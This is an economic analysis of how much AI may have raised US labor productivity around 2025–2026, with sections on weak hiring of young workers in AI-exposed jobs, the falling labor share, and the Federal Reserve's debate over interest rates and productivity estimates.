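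The 80% saving is probably too high for the economy as a whole. Claude's estimates leave out the time people spend checking or correcting its work after a conversation ends, and people tend to bring it tasks they expect it to do well. In a test on 1,000 software tasks, its time estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing tasks, but the test does not validate the 80% saving. Korinek and colleagues use a gain per task only about a quarter as large, measured in logarithms.

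Using logarithms also makes the final figure much larger. A task that takes 80% less time goes five times as fast, which is a gain of 1.6 in natural logs. To add 1.8 points a year for ten years, or about 18 points in all, such tasks would have to make up roughly 11% of paid work. Saving 80% of the time on 11% of the work frees 9% of all hours. If people used those hours to do more of everything in the same proportions, output would rise by about 10%, or 1 point a year. To get the full 18%, they would have to do much more of the work that AI had sped up, and customers would have to want it, but a company that can write invoices five times as fast does not need five times as many.

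In January, Anthropic (2026) adjusted the estimate to account for how often Claude succeeds. This lowered it from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for tasks on its consumer website and app, and to 1.0 for the often harder tasks that businesses send through their own software.

### What share of the acceleration could AI explain?

The table below compares the estimates that apply to the period around 2025 with the 0.9-point acceleration. The two company surveys are the ones that asked executives about AI's effect on sales, revenue and employment:

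| Evidence | Points added to annual labor productivity growth | Share of 0.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| US executives, sales per employee | 0.1 | About a tenth |
| Formula with Korinek and colleagues' mid-2026 inputs | 0.2 | About a fifth |
| Workers' time savings, 2024 to 2026 | 0.3 | About a third |
| Finance chiefs, revenue and employment | 0.6 | Two thirds |

The range of 0.1 to 0.3 points comes from the first three rows. The time-savings estimate belongs at the top of that range because it assumes people turned all the time they saved into output. If they turned only half of it into output, AI added less than 0.2 points. The finance chiefs' figure may be too high for the country as a whole, because their companies may have taken some of the revenue from competitors.

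AI could explain the whole 0.9 points only if the share of work hours it saved rose by nearly one percentage point from 2024 to 2025 and workers wasted none of the extra time. In the survey, that share rose by only 0.6 points over a longer period.

These shares also depend on the 1.4% baseline, which does not seem to match the official series. If the ten-year average was closer to 1.9%, productivity growth accelerated by only 0.4 points, and an AI contribution of 0.3 points would be three quarters of that. The share would be larger only because the acceleration was smaller.

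Most of these estimates also leave out data center construction, which might add another 0.1 points in a year when spending on it rises sharply.

### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem measures savings on work that people already do. It leaves out gains from new products and from companies that reorganize around AI instead of speeding up their old tasks. It also leaves out some possible obstacles. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large technology companies control the data and computing power that AI needs, and could use that position to keep out new competitors.

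The most important effect these estimates leave out may be faster research. Faster discovery could raise the growth rate for years, while a gain such as cheaper document review raises output only once. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate of 0.68 points may be a lower bound for this reason, though they warn that ideas are only part of the process. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them.

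Korinek and colleagues included research in their model and found a small effect by 2030. They assume that research spending grows in line with GDP, so if AI makes the economy 5% larger, the research budget is 5% larger too. That raises annual TFP growth from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than without AI. They consider this a likely lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

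The omission matters much less for 2025, because a material or drug that researchers discovered with AI in 2024 would still have needed testing, investment and a factory before it could add to national output.

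## Does weak hiring show that AI is replacing labor?

Weak hiring does not show that AI is replacing labor across the economy, though AI may be one reason companies are hiring fewer young people for some office jobs. In a large set of US payroll records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. But these workers are a small part of the workforce, and total employment in the most exposed occupations has grown.

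### Why the op-ed connects hiring with productivity

Suppose a company with 100 employees normally replaces the five who leave each year. If AI can do those five people's work, the company can skip the hiring and produce the same output with 95 employees, which raises output per worker by about 5%. In national data, this change appears as weak hiring with no rise in layoffs. Brynjolfsson could therefore treat a weak payroll count, together with his research on young workers, as a sign of AI's effects.

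Weak hiring does not by itself show that AI is replacing labor, because employers also hire less when they expect lower sales or when few people are looking for work. Hiring rates have fallen since 2022 even in the jobs least exposed to AI, so AI cannot explain the whole slowdown. Economists therefore look for AI's effect by comparing jobs that it can help with a lot to jobs that it can't.

### The payroll study

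Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made this comparison with records from ADP, a large payroll company. Their August update covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of companies, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, using ratings generated by the AI model GPT-4 of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks.

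| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

The 19% comes from the last two rows. For every 100 young people in each group in November 2022, there were 110 in the less exposed occupations and 89 in the more exposed ones by June 2026. The second number is 19% lower than the first. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

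Companies hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not push out more of those they already employed. A separate study, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025), found the same pattern. Fewer young people entered exposed occupations from unemployment or from outside the labor force, and those already in them were no more likely to leave.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but showed no similar decline in the second. This is some of their best evidence for AI's role in the decline, since a general slump in office hiring would not obviously affect only the first group.

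### Comparing jobs within the same company

A company that is losing customers may stop hiring for every kind of job. If such companies employ many young people in occupations exposed to AI, the drop in hiring will look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared more and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month, which cancels out anything that affects all of the company's jobs equally.

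Earlier versions of the paper led with this comparison, which put the relative decline at 13% and later at 16%. The current version leads with the 19% figure from the simpler comparison, and the within-company results have become less convincing. Under the original rules for including companies, the decline in the most exposed fifth is now about 5%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The decline in the second most exposed fifth is about 12% and statistically significant. Under looser rules, the declines are about 7% and 11%, both significant.

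These results still suggest that the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell, but by less than 19%. If AI were the main cause, the decline should be largest where exposure is highest, but it isn't.

### Overhiring, interest rates and timing

Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results after removing technology companies, and again after removing computer occupations. These checks matter because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could look like an effect of AI.

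Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and accounting for that sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 18 percentage points. This evidence is limited, because the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against this explanation.

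Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that jobs exposed to AI began deteriorating too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, also notes that the AI models of 2022 could do little office work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen partly concede this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They write that the within-company decline became significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier falls. A start in 2024 fits AI much better, because by then models had improved and more people were using them. But this argument depends on the within-company estimates, which have since weakened.

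They also traced the gap back to before the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. If the fall had only been a return to normal, it should have ended in late 2022.

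### Education and the sample

Education weakens the AI explanation more than interest rates do. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap fell to 9 points. In a second sample, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. That is plausible, but a Cleveland Fed study summarized by All4Ed (2026) found that graduates' chances of finding a job had been declining for decades, so the problem predates AI.

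Remote work might also contribute to weak hiring, because new employees can be harder to train from a distance. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that AI's apparent effect on junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the same method to the ADP records and got the opposite result, so the answer depends on which dataset is used.

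The ADP sample also overrepresents large companies and people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the survey estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Within professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 points in one source and 21 in the other. The 19% may therefore be a reasonable estimate for those industries but is probably too high for the country as a whole.

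### Companies that spend the most on AI are hiring

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) exam
ines use more directly by matching payments to AI vendors through Ramp, a corporate card and payments company, with employment records that Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. The data cover 21,559 US companies.

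Adopters in the top third for AI spending per employee had 10.2% more staff over the next two years than similar companies that had not yet adopted AI. Their entry-level staff rose by 12%, and they added people in engineering, sales and customer service. Adopters that spent less showed no significant change.

These results count against the idea that heavy use of AI always means fewer junior jobs, but they are weak evidence that AI creates jobs. The heavy spenders averaged 27 employees and were already growing quickly, and the gains were concentrated in the information sector. These companies spent about $34 per employee a month, yet by the end of the second year their estimated staff gain had reached 57%, with a wide margin of error. It is hard to believe that so little spending made companies so much larger. A startup that has just raised money is likely to buy AI tools and hire people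 at the same time.

By contrast, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum found that companies adopting AI cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). They identified adopters from job postings, which probably cover different companies than Ramp's payment records do. Both results could be right if large employers are hiring fewer beginners while small technology companies hire more. In that case, some of the jobs missing from the ADP data would have moved to companies the data doesn't cover.

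### No sign of economy-wide job losses

Unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. This is good evidence against mass layoffs. It is weaker evidence about hiring because, as Dominski and Lee note, a young person whom nobody hires as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer.

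New graduates are having a harder time than these averages suggest. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that for some of them, especially in computer science, the job market is as tough as in a major recession.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies from Denmark and the US that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also saw no significant effect on the US labor market by July, although the company's chief executive has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

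Brynjolfsson agrees that there is "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," as he told the Washington Post in an August interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He called the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening" but expected unemployment in 2030 to be within its historical range. He also said that AI's gains were starting to show up in productivity.

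This position is consistent, but it makes it unlikely that AI caused the "significantly lower labour input" in his op-ed. If AI has not noticeably reduced total employment, most of any productivity gain from it must come from workers producing more, rather than from employers needing fewer workers.

### The missing white-collar jobs

A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, gave a much larger estimate of lost hiring. It put US white-collar employment 1.5 million jobs below its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people not being hired, and name high interest rates and pandemic overhiring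 as possible causes alongside AI.

The 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace. Slower labor force growth would have left white-collar employment below that trend even without AI.

The gap could still matter for productivity. There are about 159 million jobs on US payrolls, so 1.5 million is a little under 1% of the total. If AI did all the work of the missing employees and none of them worked elsewhere, output per worker would be about 1% higher. That would add nearly 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the three and a half years since April 2023.

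This is close to an upper limit, because AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap and many of these people probably found other jobs. A graduate who works in a shop instead of an office still adds to total hours, so productivity rises only by what the graduate produces in the shop.

### How hiring fewer beginners changes the average

Productivity can also rise when companies hire fewer young people even if AI does none of their work. Beginners usually produce less per hour than experienced colleagues, so leaving them out raises the average. In this hypothetical company, an experienced employee produces $100 an hour and a beginner $50:

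| | With beginners | No beginners, no AI | No beginners, AI does their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced employees | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Beginners | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Company output per hour | $900 | $800 | $900 |
| **Output per hour worked** | **$90** | **$100** | **$112.50** |

In the second case, productivity rises by 11% although nobody works any better and the company produces less. In the third, it rises by 25% because AI has replaced the lost output. Payroll records look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, economists need to know whether output fell at the companies that stopped hiring beginners, and the ADP data do not include output.

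This change in the workforce probably has only a small effect on national productivity. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. Their employment fell by about 2% while total employment rose by 6%, so their share of jobs fell by at most three quarters of a percentage point. If they produce 40% less per hour than everyone else, this raised average productivity by about 0.3% over three and a half years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. In the growth identity, this gain is part of workforce skill, so it should not raise TFP.

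When a company hires fewer beginners, its experienced staff also spend less time training people, which makes the company look more productive at first. Later, it needs experienced people whom it never trained. Brynjolfsson similarly warned in August that companies that don't hire at "the base of the pyramid" will lack those workers when they need them.

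## What does faster productivity growth mean for pay and interest rates?

Faster productivity growth lets companies raise pay without raising prices, but American workers have received only part of the gain. Between 2022 and 2025, output per hour rose 7.7%, while average hourly pay rose 3.7% after inflation. Economists disagree about what faster productivity growth means for interest rates, because it lowers companies' costs but also encourages spending. By late October 2026 the Federal Reserve had raised rates, with inflation well above its 2% target.

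### Unit labor costs and the labor share

A unit labor cost is what a company pays its workers for each unit they produce. The labor share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation:

unit labor cost = hourly pay ÷ output per hour

labor share = unit labor cost ÷ price per unit

In this hypothetical company, workers produce 2% more per hour and get a 4% raise:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
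|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 10 units | 10.2 units | +2% |
| Hourly pay | $60.00 | $62.40 | +4% |
| Unit labor cost | $6.00 | $6.12 | +2% |
| Price per unit | $10.00 | $10.30 | +3% |
| **Labor share** | **60%** | **59.4%** | **−0.6 points** |

If consumer prices also rise by 3%, the workers' real pay goes up by about 1%, half as much as their productivity. The labor share falls because the company raised its price by more than its labor cost per unit rose. If it had raised the price by only 2%, the labor share would have stayed at 60%.

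The national figures look much like this example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports these changes over the year to the third quarter of 2026:

| | Nonfarm business | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including benefits | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Output per hour | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Unit labor costs | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Real hourly pay | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Manufacturers gave nearly the same raises as other businesses, but their productivity hardly grew, so their labor costs per unit of output rose much faster. Pay in manufacturing did not follow the industry's own productivity, possibly because manufacturers compete with other employers for many of the same workers.

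The labor share in the nonfarm business sector was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is consistent with AI shifting income from workers to the owners of capital, but it isn't good evidence of that, because capital's share had been rising for years before generative AI, and the labor share falls whenever prices rise faster than unit labor costs, whatever the reason. Part of the gap between productivity and real pay may also come from consumer prices rising faster than the prices of what businesses produce, a difference that doesn't reduce the labor share.

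The pay figures are averages, so they also don't describe a typical worker. Large raises for a few people can increase the average, and so can hiring fewer beginners.

The labor share could become more informative later. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, an August 2026 commentary, cites a survey in which economists expected the share to fall several points more by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. An unusually large fall in the share in the industries that use AI most would be better evidence than the national figure.

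### The argument for lower rates

The Federal Reserve raises interest rates to slow spending when inflation is too high and lowers them when the economy is weak. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, argued in 2026 that AI would make lower rates possible. In his scenario, spending on data centers eventually makes workers more productive, so the economy can grow faster without inflation. "That should take the pressure off the Fed," he told CNBC, according to Quartz.

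The argument depends on unit labor costs. If companies raise prices in line with those costs, inflation is roughly pay growth minus productivity growth. With pay growing by 4% a year, inflation would be 2.5% if productivity grew by 1.5%, but only 1.5% if productivity grew by 2.5%.

Labor costs do not explain the inflation of 2026. Unit labor costs rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, while the pay figures imply that consumer prices rose by about 3.5%. Higher productivity may have kept inflation from being higher, but it did not bring it down to the target.

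The precedent for Hassett's argument is Alan Greenspan's policy as Fed chairman in the 1990s. In her February 2026 speech, Daly recalled that companies were investing heavily in computers in the mid-1990s, but official data for 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup in productivity growth. Unemployment was low enough to worry the Fed's rate-setting committee, and standard models supported raising rates.

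Greenspan distrusted the productivity figures because they did not fit the surge in investment. He looked at data on individual industries and talked to executives. Retailers were using computers to hold less stock, and trucking companies were using GPS to reduce empty trips. He concluded that productivity could grow faster and that the Fed did not need to raise rates to prevent inflation. The committee was patient, and the economy boomed. Later revisions showed that productivity growth had begun to rise before 1995.

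This is a weaker precedent for cutting rates than it first appears, because Greenspan argued against raising them. Daly notes that the economy of the 1990s also benefited from deregulation, globalization and stable food and energy prices. In July 2026, by contrast, energy, food and other goods added about 1.2 percentage points to inflation, compared with nothing on average in 2016–2019, according to Li.

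Greenspan also had to explain why the official figures showed no boom. In 2026 those figures already showed faster productivity growth, and the harder question was whether it would last. Daly recommended Greenspan's method but did not present his policy as one to copy.

### The argument for higher rates

Faster growth can also raise the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it down. People who expect higher incomes have less reason to save, and companies that expect better returns want to borrow and invest more. In a common textbook model:

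neutral real rate = impatience + s × expected growth in consumption per person

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and s measures how strongly they want to keep their spending steady over time. If s is 1, a one percentage point rise in growth raises the neutral rate by one point. If the Fed then left its own rate unchanged, it would be stimulating the economy more than before.

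In his May 2026 speech, *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, John Williams used the New York Fed's model of the economy to simulate a lasting rise in productivity growth. When everyone in the model recognized the change at once, real interest rates jumped, investment fell sharply and inflation hardly changed. The fall in investment does not match the 1990s, when investment boomed.

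The results were more realistic when people recognized the change slowly. Consumption and investment both grew faster, and real interest rates rose later. Companies' costs fell before wages and prices fully adjusted, which held inflation down for some time.

So both sides of the debate can be right about different periods, because faster productivity growth can reduce inflation at first and still require higher real interest rates in the long run. Williams added that rates rise sooner when the gains depend on new equipment, because companies must first invest heavily. He avoided speculating about AI, but this case seems to fit it best because AI needs so many data centers.

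Investment was strong. Money and Banking calculated that spending on information equipment, software and research contributed about one percentage point to GDP growth by early 2026, close to the 1999 peak. That category covers much more than AI, and the calculation does not subtract imports, so it overstates AI's boost to US output. But imported servers still add to demand for chips, and buyers of other electronics may pay more as a result.

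### Why a new trend is hard to recognize

Williams calls the delay in noticing a change in trend "the recognition problem". In the 1970s, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend only gradually, then cut it sharply in 1979, many years after growth had slowed. Professional forecasters also took several years to fully recognize the changes of the mid-1990s and mid-2000s.

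This caution was reasonable. Williams found that forecasters' estimates closely matched those from a Kalman filter, a statistical method for separating a trend from noise. In its simplest form, it works like this:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

The gain is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as a change in the trend. Suppose the forecaster initially estimates trend growth at 1.5%, the gain is 0.2 and productivity grows by 3% every year. The estimate rises to 1.8% after one year but only to about 2.2% after three. With a higher gain, the forecaster would detect a real change sooner but would also mistake more temporary jumps for changes in the trend.

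### What the Fed has said and done

At the January 2026 meeting, several members of the rate-setting committee expected faster productivity growth to hold inflation down, according to minutes from TrendMacro (2026). Investors were betting on lower interest rates.

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in May, had been even more optimistic about AI. He had called it "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes", Quartz reports. But he told senators at his confirmation hearing that the central bank needed better data and should not bet on gains that might never come, according to Asianet Newsable.

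At his first meeting as chairman, in June, the committee voted 12–0 to keep its rate at 3.50–3.75%. Its statement described productivity growth and investment as strong, JBizNews reports. But most members thought strong AI investment could help push growth above what the economy could sustain and make inflation more persistent, according to Newsquawk (2026). At the July meeting, the Fed's staff attributed the rise in inflation for goods other than food and energy largely to tariffs and "AI-related price pressures", according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*.

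Warsh also set up a task force on productivity and jobs. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists the task force's leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. All three work for companies that build AI or invest in it, which gives them useful knowledge but also an incentive to reach optimistic conclusions. FedScoop reports that Warsh told Congress the Fed would still make the decisions.

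On August 28, Warsh still listed it as an open question whether AI would cause a significant, lasting rise in productivity (*In Our Time*, 2026). He said the task force's recommendations would have "no bearing" on current decisions. Inflation was 3.7%, and he wanted the Fed to focus mainly on prices.

The Fed then raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 3.75–4%. It left the rate there on October 28, but two of the committee's 12 voting members, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted another increase. Warsh said the "monetary medicine" was beginning to work, according to *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026).

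Warsh discussed AI again at a conference in San Francisco on November 16, where he described three scenarios. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) notes that they were illustrations, not forecasts. In the best one, growth stays above its long-run average and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In another, growth is just as persistent but automation raises unemployment. In the third, AI investments disappoint, stock prices fall and the economy slows.

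He did not mention inflation, though many of his colleagues blamed data center construction for rising prices. Several also signaled support for raising rates again in December, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). So as of early December, the Fed's leaders took the possibility of an AI boom seriously but were not using it as a reason to cut rates.

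### What happens when an early estimate is wrong

If productivity growth has risen and the Fed doesn't notice, it may raise rates to prevent inflation that was not coming, and people may lose jobs unnecessarily. If the Fed expects a productivity boom to last and it fades, the Fed may keep rates too low and let inflation rise. Money and Banking cites research by the economist Athanasios Orphanides, who blamed the second mistake for much of the inflation of the 1970s. Policymakers had not noticed that productivity growth had slowed, so they thought the economy had room to expand when it did not.

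The Taylor rule, a formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, shows how such an error affects interest rates:

interest rate = neutral real rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2%) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is how far output is above or below what the economy can sustain. Suppose the Fed wrongly believes that productivity growth has risen by one percentage point. Each year, its estimate of sustainable output becomes another 1% too high, so the output gap looks another point lower than it is. But the Fed should also raise its estimate of the neutral rate, by one point if s is 1:

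| Time since the error began | Effect of the output gap | Effect of the neutral rate | Total error in the interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.5 points | +1 point | +0.5 points |
| 2 years | −1 point | +1 point | 0 |
| 4 years | −2 points | +1 point | −1 point |

The rate is too high at first and too low later. A policymaker who counts the extra output but ignores the higher neutral rate would set rates too low from the start. Hassett's argument, as he presented it, could lead to this mistake.

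Errors in estimates of the output gap often last for years. Money and Banking compared early estimates with current ones for 111 quarters and found an average revision of 1.2 percentage points, enough to change the Taylor rule's interest rate by 0.6 points. In 21 quarters, the early estimate had the wrong sign. From 2002 to 2014, every early estimate made the economy look weaker relative to its capacity than the current estimate does.

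Estimates of labor costs are also revised. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of annualized productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. That change alone would have suggested less pressure on inflation, but the agency raised its estimate of hourly pay growth by more, from 2.6% to 4.0%, so estimated growth in unit labor costs rose from 1.2% to 1.9%.

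Even an accurate estimate of productivity growth would have been a poor reason to cut interest rates in February 2026. Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7% growth in 2025 was only 0.4 percentage points above the current official figure, but inflation rose during 2026 and the Fed raised rates.

The Fed could limit the damage by relying less on estimates of the output gap. Orphanides and Williams proposed rules that respond to changes in economic activity instead of its level. Orphanides found that early estimates of the change in the gap were about ten times as accurate as estimates of the gap itself. Such rules still require an estimate of how fast sustainable output is growing, so they would not fully protect the Fed if it misjudged AI's effect on productivity growth.
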